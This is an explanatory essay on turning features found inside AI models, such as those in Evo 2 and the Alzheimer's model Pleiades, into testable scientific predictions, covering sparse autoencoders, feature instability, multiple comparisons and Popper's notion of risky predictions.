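# Turning Features Found Inside AI Models into Risky Quantitative Predictions

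## From network activations to claims about the world

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to learn how it arrives at its outputs. The field grew out of work on AI safety, but researchers increasingly apply its tools to models of DNA, proteins, cells and scientific images to make scientific discoveries. A network that predicts such data well may have learned regularities that no scientist has written down, and researchers might find them by inspecting the network. Inspection usually yields a pattern inside the network and a few words describing it. Turning that description into a claim about biology or physics that new data could refute takes further steps, any of which can fail.

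AI safety researchers use the term "microscope AI" for training a model in order to study it instead of deploying it. Evan Hubinger described the proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Researchers would train a predictive model on the data they want to understand and use transparency tools to check that the model performs no optimization of its own. They would then use the tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and use that knowledge to guide human decisions. This way, nobody has to build a highly capable agent and trust it to act well. Hubinger acknowledged that he didn't know how much effort extracting the knowledge would take, whether better-informed humans could replace agents, or whether modelling can be clearly separated from optimizing. He assumed that studying a model teaches us about the data it was trained on. He quoted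 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compared a network to a telescope, because we learn something about the telescope by looking through it but mostly learn about the stars. The comparison is generous, since astronomers know what their lenses do to light and nobody yet understands a large network that well.

### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes one list of numbers from another. An activation is the value of one unit in a layer for a given input. A weighted sum of many units' values, which measures how far the list points in some direction, is also an activation. A feature is a unit or direction that responds to a recurring pattern in the inputs.

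Researchers study directions because examining single units often misses information that a group of units carries jointly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the brain, in which experimenters could still decode task variables from prefrontal cortex activity after excluding every individually selective neuron.

The main example here is Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026), it was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. It predicts the next letter in a sequence. Its smaller version has 32 layers, and the 26th produces a list of 4,096 activations at each letter.

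A probe is a small classifier that takes such activations as input and tries to predict something specified in advance. If it succeeds, a simple rule can extract that information from the activations. For *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA models, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish bacterial DNA from the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for chance. They also ran the test on copies of the models with random weights, a control worth copying. For Nucleotide Transformer v2, the score was 0.951 with the trained weights and 0.583 with random ones. A probe can thus do fairly well on a network that has learned nothing, because the DNA itself carries the information and a random network preserves some of it.

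Attribution methods take one decision at a time and give each part of the input a share of the credit for the output, for instance by computing how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. The resulting maps can look very convincing, but Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which such maps had little to do with the computation they were supposed to explain.

Neither tool is much good for finding something nobody has thought of. A probe needs a named target, and an attribution map covers a single decision. Sparse autoencoders are the usual answer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. The version in Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, is a standard one. Write $x$ for the list of $d$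 activations that a layer produces at one position in the input, such as one patch of an image or one letter of DNA. The autoencoder computes a longer list $f(x)$ of $n$ feature activations, and from $f(x)$ it computes $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

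Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of $n \times d$ weights, $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a table of $d \times n$ weights, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are lists of constant offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. Training adjusts all these weights and offsets, together written $\theta$, so as to make the following quantity small on average:

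$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The term $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $x$ and their counterparts in $\hat{x}$. $S(f(x))$ is the sparsity penalty, which Beattie and colleagues compute during training as the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two, so raising it makes fewer features active at once but worsens the reconstruction.

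This objective rewards the autoencoder only for copying activations efficiently. It has no term for phages, other biology, or even the network's final output. The resulting features often make sense to people, but the objective does not require them to. The dictionary is also not unique. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained several autoencoders independently and found that individual features were unstable from run to run, although the larger subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

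### How one Evo 2 feature got its label

The interpretability company Goodfire trained the autoencoder for Evo 2. *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) explains that the company replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Over a batch of $B$ letters, the autoencoder keeps the $kB$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary has 32,768 features and $k = 64$, so an average of 64 features are active at each letter.

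One of them, number 19746, became the "prophage feature". A prophage is the genome of a phage that has inserted itself into a bacterium's chromosome. The team took stretches of DNA from 100 randomly chosen microbial genomes, each centred on a region that geNomad, an existing detection program, had marked as phage. For every feature, they compared the mean activation inside the marked regions with the mean activation outside, and feature 19746 showed the largest difference. They then measured its activation along the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and found that it was active on the prophages in the reference annotation. The record of where and how strongly a feature is active is the feature readout, and the name people give the feature, here "prophage", is the feature label.

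The team also altered the DNA to test the feature, which many teams don't do. Bacteria store short pieces of phage DNA, called spacers, in CRISPR arrays, where copies of a repeated sequence separate the spacers. Feature 19746 is active on spacers, which fits the label. But when the team scrambled the letters of every spacer, removing the phage sequence, the activation pattern did not change. When they kept the spacers but replaced each repeat with a different scrambled sequence, the pattern disappeared. When they replaced every repeat with the *same* scrambled sequence, the feature stopped activating on only the first two spacers.

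The team reasonably concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phage DNA and has not simply memorized phage sequences. But in this part of the genome, the feature seems to depend on repetition, and someone who saw only this experiment would be unlikely to label it "prophage".

Even the wording of the label varies. Goodfire wrote that Evo 2 had "learned to identify prophage sequences", while the *Nature* abstract mentions only "representations associated with biological features", including prophage regions. The search supports only the weaker wording. It picked the best of 32,768 candidates by their agreement with geNomad, so it was bound to find some agreement. The test on a separately assembled set of genomes is more informative.

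Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was cleanly active on the prophages. In others its baseline was noisy, or it activated in a few places unrelated to prophages. After smoothing and clustering of the signal, the feature's average MCC was 0.636. A classifier using Evo 2's activations reached 0.680, and geNomad scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. The feature therefore carries information about prophages, but unevenly across genomes, and it detects them less accurately than geNomad, which helped to find the feature.

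### Three claims under one label

Someone who speaks of "the prophage feature" could be making any of three claims. The response claim is that the feature responds to prophages. The use claim is that Evo 2's predictions about the next letter depend on the feature. A world claim is about bacteria themselves. For example, the feature is also active on some regions that geNomad did not mark, and a biologist might propose that those regions came from phages. Quite different evidence would be needed to settle each claim.

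A response claim can be true even when the use claim is false. Hu and colleagues report that experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorize it. They also cite findings that language models encode grammatical properties their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the decoded information matters for the model's behaviour. The scrambling experiments on feature 19746 do not test the use claim, because they change the DNA and record the feature. Testing it requires changing the feature and recording the output, for example by setting the feature to zero and checking whether Evo 2 gets worse at predicting letters inside prophages.

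Such interventions can also mislead. When researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) from a language model, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the model made no use of the head. The opposite error is also possible. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region stops the singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes a deficit from which the birds recover. Hu and colleagues attribute the sudden loss to disruption downstream, and they use it to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that the output depends on a component without showing what the component does.

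A use claim can also be true when the world claim is false, and this gap is more serious for scientific discovery. The textbook example is a model that forecasts storms from barometer readings. The model uses the readings and forecasts well, but holding the barometer's needle in place would not prevent a storm.

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) collects examples from current science. Models of single cells such as Geneformer and scGPT predict gene activity, but one study of their attention patterns found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Consistent with this, another study found that such models did no better than simple baselines at predicting the effects of perturbing a gene. In physics, Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the trajectories accurately, but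 probing showed that they had not acquired Newtonian mechanics. The networks do use what they compute, and it works on the orbits they were tested on, but a physicist who took it for a law of nature would be wrong.

The failure is milder for prophages. Lindsey and colleagues manually reviewed 305 regions that at least two DNA models had flagged as phage but that the published annotations did not include. They judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Another 113 showed weak phage signal, 47 were genomic islands or similar mobile elements, and 31 were unlikely to be phages. They think most of the flagged regions are real mobile DNA that resembles a prophage in composition and structure. The label "phage" was therefore too narrow for what the models had detected.

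The three claims do not each depend on the one before. A feature that the model never uses could still be a good way to find prophages. Evidence that the model uses a feature is a reason to take it seriously, since training tends to keep what helps prediction, but that evidence cannot replace a test on bacteria.

### The gap between model and world

Hu and colleagues and Posner and colleagues both treat this gap as the central problem, but they disagree about how to handle it. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found inside a model primarily as a source of hypotheses. A network may predict well through computations unlike the processes that generated its training data, so researchers need separate evidence that the two match. Hu and colleagues want researchers to describe the mechanism precisely enough to yield discriminating predictions about the domain, then test those predictions without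 relying on the interpretability analysis and, where possible, without the model. These tests could use new datasets, behavioural experiments, interventions or measurements specific to the field.

Posner and colleagues are more pessimistic. Interpretability, they write, "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", and they think better inspection tools would not change this. They blame training, which optimizes a network to predict without constraining how it organizes what it learns. If the network never learned the real mechanism, no tool can extract it. They propose building a different kind of system, the mechanistic world model, whose training would favour a small set of reusable mechanisms acting on explicit variables.

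The orbit and single-cell results show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct mechanism. This weakens any argument from a model's accuracy to the truth of its features, but it does not show that correct mechanisms are rare. Posner and colleagues themselves report that autoencoders on the protein model ESM-2 recovered binding sites and structural motifs, and they leave open whether scale alone might produce the abilities they want. But these were rediscoveries of things biologists already knew and could recognize. Beattie and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their work on images recovered known anatomical traits of fish and butterflies, and they leave the discovery of unknown ones for the future. The results so far therefore give little idea of how often an unfamiliar feature would pass a test. Whether correct mechanisms are common or rare, any single claim has to be tested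 against evidence from outside the model, though its failure would be less surprising if they are rare.

### Statistical terms

Suppose a feature is more active on average in samples from patients than in samples from healthy people, and a researcher wants to know whether this is more than chance. The null hypothesis is the claim the researcher tries to reject, in this case that the two groups do not differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many fields reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. This threshold is too lenient for a researcher who tests a whole dictionary of features. If the dictionary had 32,768 features and none of them really differed between the groups, about 1,600 would still have p-values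 below 0.05.

The effect size is how large the difference is, often measured in standard deviations, which describe how much individual samples vary. Power is the probability that the test will reject the null hypothesis if a real effect of a given size exists, and it grows with the number of samples. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

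AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three cases have activations of 5, 3 and 1, and two non-cases have 2 and 0, the case is higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Beattie and colleagues ranked butterfly features with a rescaled version, twice the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. This version is 0 at chance and discards the direction of the difference, since AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 both become 0.6.

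These quantities can lead to very different conclusions. Two hypothetical studies might both observe an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, one with 50 people in each group and one with 5,000. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the small study has a p-value of about 0.32, a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.59, and only about 17% power to detect a true effect of this size. The large study has a p-value below one in a billion billion and a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.24. The AUROC is about 0.56 in both, so using the feature to tell patients from healthy people would be only slightly better than flipping a coin.

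## Why one feature label allows many different predictions

A feature label is a few words long, but a claim that new data could refute has to specify what to measure, in whom, and what result to expect. A recent study of Alzheimer's disease shows how much researchers have to add to a label to make such a claim. The company Prima Mente had built a model that detects the disease from blood samples, and Goodfire examined it to find out which signals it uses. Their joint write-up, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), proposes the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood as a new kind of marker for the disease.

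### The Alzheimer's blood test

Dying cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood, where laboratories can collect and sequence them. Cells attach chemical tags, called methyl groups, to some letters of their DNA. The pattern of these tags, called methylation, differs between cell types, so it gives a hint about which cells died. The length of a fragment depends on how the cell had packed its DNA. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from the enzymes that cut it. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026) explains that about 147 letters are thought to wrap around each spool while a linker protein stabilizes about 20 more. This fits the most common fragment length in blood plasma, about 167 letters.

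Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) trained Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA and used it to detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease (*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*). Each token is either one DNA letter or a mark for a methyl group. The largest version of the model has 7 billion adjustable weights. For the Alzheimer's classifier, they used more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The researchers kept only fragments from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. They then trained another network to combine Pleiades's activations into one list of numbers per region, and to combine those lists into one per person.

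Goodfire first used probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately but its position in the genome less well. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution to find the features that the disease classifier's output depended on most. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on it.

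This gave Goodfire a label, "fragment length", but to test it on patients, the team had to decide what to calculate. They chose seven measures, including the mean, the median, percentiles and the share of fragments in certain size ranges. They calculated each measure in 354 regions linked to four cell types, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate variables. To reduce the influence of differences in sample processing, they replaced each value with its rank among the same person's 354 regions. They then ran a selection procedure on 100 resampled versions of the training cohort and kept the eleven variables that were selected at least 90 times. They combined these into a classifier using logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the sum into a probability.

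The test used 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, the team applied the same selection procedure to methylation patterns and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, two kinds of marker that other researchers had proposed.

| Variables in the classifier | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
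|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best when each of the three kinds of marker was used alone, but the evidence comes almost entirely from these 25 people. In the training cohort, about 124 of the 2,478 variables would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone, and resampling the same 81 people would reproduce many of those differences. The OPTIMA test avoids this problem because its participants were not used in the selection, but it is small. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, so a larger sample could narrow or reverse the gap.

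The researchers also ran their final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset and got an AUROC of 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. They took this to suggest that the signal might be specific to Alzheimer's.

Goodfire acknowledges that the training data came from a single cohort, both samples were small, and the participants came from a narrow range of places and backgrounds. It also says that interpretability can show what drives the model's predictions without showing whether this reflects the disease or how the data was collected. Goodfire leaves the biological mechanism to future experiments.

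### What "fragment length" leaves open

The eleven variables are one way of making the label precise. A biologist who knew only the label would probably have tried something simpler, such as comparing the typical fragment length in patients and healthy people. Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, had already made this comparison while checking the quality of their samples. The median length was slightly longer in the 35 patients (167 letters) than in the 35 controls (165 letters), with a p-value of 0.451.

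This result does not contradict Goodfire's. If every fragment in a patient's blood became five letters shorter, the mean length would fall by five letters in all 354 regions, but their ranking would stay the same. The ranked variables mostly capture which regions have relatively short or long fragments within one person. Goodfire's result is therefore different from the claim that Alzheimer's patients have shorter fragments, and either could be true without the other.

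Even two measurements of length in the same people can give different impressions. Macías and colleagues also measured how much of the DNA in each sample fell outside the expected size range, using a method that covered pieces of up to 48,500 letters. The share was about 55% in patients and 42% in controls, with a p-value of 0.07. That is still not significant by the usual convention, but someone looking for support for the label would find it much more encouraging than the other length measurement's p-value of 0.451. The researchers treated this DNA as carryover from sample extraction and adjusted their later analyses for it.

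The label also doesn't specify what counts as short, or whether patients should have more short fragments or fewer. *Genomics and Epigenomics Approaches for the Quantification of Circulating Tumor DNA* reports that cancer patients have more fragments of 20 to 150 letters. A fragment of 160 letters is shorter than the typical 167, but it would not count as short by the cancer researchers' definition. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* reports a shift in the other direction. In the parts of the genome the study compared, stroke patients had a larger share of fragments of 300 to 400 letters, and healthy people had a larger share of fragments of 75 to 250. A researcher who expects Alzheimer's to resemble cancer would therefore predict the opposite of one who expects it to resemble stroke.

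The choice of population can matter just as much. Macías and colleagues compared methylation in patients and controls, without correcting for the number of comparisons. They found 286 positions that differed when neither group carried APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and 980 when they compared patients who did carry it with the same controls. Fragment length may or may not depend on the variant in a similar way. Researchers also have to specify whether a prediction covers people with early symptoms, for whom a blood test would be most useful, or only people already diagnosed.

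"Fragment length matters" would be true with an AUROC of 0.56 or 0.95, although the first would be nearly useless in a clinic and the second might be good enough for a diagnostic test. It would also be true whether the risk rose steadily as fragments got shorter, jumped below some threshold, or was highest when fragments were unusually short or long.

Finally, a claim about fragment length may or may not be causal. Alzheimer's might change how brain or immune cells die, and so the fragments they release. But age, another illness or the handling of the blood sample might also affect fragment length and happen to differ between patients and controls. All these explanations can fit the same classifier and AUROC. Distinguishing between them requires other studies, such as one that tests whether the difference disappears when one laboratory processes all samples in the same way.

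### Counting the candidate claims

A researcher can combine these choices, so each one multiplies the number of candidate claims. The table starts from Goodfire's 2,478 variables and adds a few modest options.

| Choice | Options | Claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which measure, in which region | 2,478 | 2,478 |
| Higher or lower in patients | 2 | 4,956 |
| Actual value, or rank within the person | 2 | 9,912 |
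| Early symptoms, diagnosed, or diagnosed with APOE ε4 | 3 | 29,736 |
| Steady relation, or a jump at a threshold | 2 | 59,472 |
| Effect of the disease, or of something else | 2 | 118,944 |

The total overstates the number of distinct claims. For example, the mean and the median of the same fragments usually move together, so a test of one is nearly a test of the other. But the table also leaves out effect size and counts only claims about single variables. Goodfire's classifier uses eleven variables at once, and there are about $5 \times 10^{29}$ ways to choose eleven from 2,478.

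In *The Power of Quantitative Thinking*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1998) made a similar calculation for psychoanalysis. An analyst interpreting a dream has to decide which need it expresses, which defence the dreamer uses against that need, and which person or thing the need is directed at. With 20 needs, 20 defences and 40 objects, there are 20 × 20 × 40 = 16,000 possible readings. Meehl wrote that "with a little ingenuity and plenty of looseness, explanations abound," and described the difficulty as having far too many unknowns for the number of equations.

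The comparison with dream interpretation is a little unfair to Goodfire. Anyone with the sequencing data can calculate a fragment length variable, while two analysts may disagree about whether a dream expresses a given need. More importantly, Goodfire selected its eleven variables in one group of people and tested them in another. Having many candidates does no harm if researchers commit to one before they see the data that will test it. If they choose afterwards, some candidate will nearly always fit, just as some interpretation will fit a dream.

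### Why a closer look at the features does not settle the matter

The feature readout doesn't determine these choices. If a feature were active only on fragments shorter than 147 letters, for instance, a researcher could take the threshold from the network. Goodfire tried something similar by projecting Pleiades's activations into three dimensions, where fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. The team then measured how sharply the curve bent at each length, looking for lengths that the model represents with unusual precision. The results section mentions a minimum of curvature around 167 letters, while the discussion mentions peaks at 147 and 167. If either a minimum or a peak can mark a length as special, a researcher could take several thresholds from the plot and would have no rule for choosing between them.

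The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Each feature has one list of weights for detecting it and another for rebuilding the original activations. For each type of list, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average similarity. They called a feature shared if both lists gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means two lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders this way, about 35% of the features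 in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

Many of the unshared features had good labels, so they did not appear to be just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses. They also found that autoencoders with a fixed limit on the number of active features were less stable than those with a sparsity penalty. Goodfire used a variant of the fixed limit on Pleiades, so another training run might well have produced a different set of nine features.

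More recent work is more favorable to autoencoders. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a small autoencoder finds the most common features in the data and that larger ones add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger size they tried, up to about 131,000. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Paulo and Belrose had likewise found that the most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine of their autoencoders.

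Both sets of results come from language models, but together they suggest what would happen with Pleiades. Every fragment has a length, so almost any autoencoder trained on this model would probably contain features that track it. Retraining the autoencoder would likely produce features with the same broad label, but it is much less certain that each would respond to the same exact range of lengths, which a researcher would need to know to choose a threshold.

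A feature can also stay inactive on inputs that fit its label. People usually label a feature by looking at inputs that activate it, so they don't learn how often similar inputs fail to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this for an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it and had another language model write 10 similar ones without seeing any label. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

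Most features did well. Among the 1,347 whose activations an automated test had found easiest to explain, 82 (about 6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were similar to the originals, the researchers had people judge 62 that had failed to activate the relevant feature. The judges found 79% of these indistinguishable from the examples that had activated it, compared with 83% of the new texts that did activate it, so the low scores are genuine. The scores may also understate the problem, because the researchers kept only 2,061 of their initial 10,000 features, dropping those that were too rarely active or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity was lower on average in larger autoencoders.

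One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra because the autoencoder has a separate algebra feature and is trained to use few features at once. Similarly, a DNA feature labelled "short fragments" might be inactive on short fragments with a certain methylation pattern. A biologist who then counted all short fragments would be testing a broader claim than the readout supports, and a null result would be hard to interpret.

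The way researchers pick features adds another difficulty, because different scores measure different things. Goodfire picked Evo 2's prophage feature by a difference in mean activation, but it picked the nine Alzheimer's features by gradient attribution. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why the two methods can disagree. Write $H$ for the activations on an input, $F(H)$ for the model's output, and $\Delta(H)$ for a change that a researcher makes to the activations. The average effect of a small change is approximately

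$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient, a list of how fast the output rises as each activation increases, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Correlations and differences in means use only the activations and outputs that occur on ordinary inputs, and these may not determine $\alpha$. Suppose a model has two activations, $a$ and $b$, and its output is $a + cb$ for some constant $c$. If $b$ is zero on every ordinary input, the output on those inputs is $a$ for every value of $c$. But raising $b$ by 1 changes the output by $c$, which could be large, zero or negative. Someone with access to the network can find $c$ by calculating the gradient.

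Guo and colleagues tested this on four combinations of language model and autoencoder, using 7,063 prompts from eleven tasks to select features and 1,755 others to measure effects. When removing a single feature changed the output, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for a linear probe. In many of its misses, the probe may have predicted no change rather than the opposite direction, because a probe that reads only the last word of a prompt predicts no change for a feature that is never active there.

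In one example, which the researchers chose after their main analyses, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an association-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, but removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Goodfire's use of gradients on Pleiades was therefore a sensible way to find out what the disease classifier depends on. The sign of the gradient could also suggest whether to expect more or fewer short fragments in patients. But a gradient supports only a claim about what the model uses, and that could be an artefact of sample processing. It also doesn't determine whether a researcher should calculate a median or a percentile, or which patients to recruit.

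Stricter statistics for selecting features do not settle which prediction a label implies either. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, took the 512 most active features from one layer of a small language model and tested which of them carry information about whether a film review is positive. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the reviews. It keeps the features that clearly outperform their own copies, and 129 did so at a threshold meant to hold false discoveries to 10% on average. Enkhbayar treats the other 75% as noise, but that claim is too strong because a real but weak feature can also fail the test. The method also approximates the activations with a bell-shaped distribution, although they are never negative and are often exactly zero. Even if it worked perfectly,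 the filter could only reduce the number of false associations, and each of the 129 features would still need a label that leaves open the same choices about what to predict.

### How a label survives a null result

A broad label is true if any one of its candidate claims is true. Researchers would have to refute every candidate to refute the label, but a single success seems to confirm it. If 20 false claims each have a 5% chance of passing a test and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. So a group that tests all 20 will probably find some support for the label even though none of its claims is true. If only one claim passes and the group publishes only that result, nobody else will know about the 19 failures.

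The label "fragment length" has already survived one null result in this way, though legitimately. The comparison of medians by Macías and colleagues counts against the simplest candidate claim, but it did not test Goodfire's claim about regions. Older evidence also supports the label. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* (2025), a review, mentions a comparison in which patients and controls had similar amounts of DNA in their plasma but notably different fragmentation patterns. These findings can all be correct because "fragmentation pattern" can mean many things.

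A supporter could make the same move after almost any future result. If the eleven variables failed in a larger cohort, the supporter could choose another eleven. If all 2,478 failed, the supporter could turn to Goodfire's wider term, "fragmentomics". *Genomics and Epigenomics Approaches for the Quantification of Circulating Tumor DNA* defines that field to also include where fragments break and which letters they end with. Replacing a failed claim with a narrower one can be good science if someone then tests the new claim on new data, but it means the label itself was never at risk of being refuted.

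The Parkinson's check has a similar weakness. Because the AUROC was 0.51, Goodfire could suggest that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. If it had been 0.75, Goodfire could have proposed a general signal of neurodegeneration, which would have been just as interesting and just as compatible with "fragment length". A score near 0.5 could also mean that the classifier fails on that dataset because the samples were collected or sequenced differently. The case for a specific signal would be much stronger if the classifier detected Alzheimer's patients from the same source but not the Parkinson's patients.

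In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Meehl complained of the same pattern in the "soft" areas of psychology. He wrote that theories there tend to be neither refuted nor corroborated, but fade away as people lose interest. Feature labels could easily fade in the same way. A few groups would find an association, others would not, each would have measured something slightly different, and eventually everyone would move on to another model.

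### Labels as a way of choosing what to study

Goodfire would reply that a label can be useful without being a refutable claim. It calls its contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning that looking inside the model helps researchers decide which experiments to do first. According to *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page promoting Goodfire's services, Prima Mente needed to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could validate specific markers and seek regulatory approval. A laboratory can't test everything about the millions of fragments in a blood sample. Based on earlier work on Alzheimer's, the company would have focused on methylation. The features pointed to fragment length instead, which did better in the OPTIMA cohort.

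This is a good defence. The instability of individual features also matters much less here, because the decision to measure fragment length does not depend on any one feature's exact threshold. A broad label can even help at this stage, since a researcher who commits too early to one region and one cut-off may miss a real effect nearby.

But triage has to be judged differently, by how often it leads to claims that later pass a test, compared with other ways of choosing. Goodfire has provided one case. Its comparison with methylation and cell type is the right kind of evidence, since all three went through the same selection procedure, but it rests on 25 people. It is also unclear how much the features contributed. Goodfire chose its seven measures partly because cancer researchers had already linked short fragments to disease, and a biologist who knew that literature might have tried fragment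 length without examining Pleiades. A stronger case would need many labels from several models, a record of the failures, and a comparison group of hypotheses that experts proposed without seeing the features.

Triage can also lead researchers to drop a useful signal. Methylation variables alone did hardly better than guessing, but adding them to fragment length raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. That gain is well within the uncertainty of such a small test. Still, a laboratory that read the label as "study fragment length instead of methylation" might miss a real improvement.

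A label that has been useful for triage gives researchers a reason to fund measurements of fragment length in more people. It does not establish that Alzheimer's changes fragment length, or that any particular difference will appear in the next cohort. Goodfire reports that validation in larger cohorts is under way. A poor result will count against the original, specific claim only if the team keeps the same eleven variables and weights. If they select variables again from all 2,478, they will have a new classifier, and the original claim will remain untested.

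## What makes a prediction risky

A claim that fits every possible result cannot fail a test, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought some of the most admired theories of his youth had this flaw. Popper (1962), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, although he had never seen the child. Popper then compared a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who dies trying to save the child. According to Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory could explain both men just as easily. Popper could not think of any behaviour that would count against either theory, and he decided that this was a weakness,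 although the theories' admirers saw it as a strength.

Einstein's theory of gravity, which astronomers tested in the same year, could easily have failed. It implied that the sun bends passing light, so stars near the sun should appear slightly further from it than they are. Sunlight normally hides these stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse and compare the picture with one taken at night. The theory would have been wrong if there had been no shift, which Popper wrote is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. He called this a risky prediction. In his view, a confirmation should count only if someone who did not know the theory would have expected a result that contradicts the theory.

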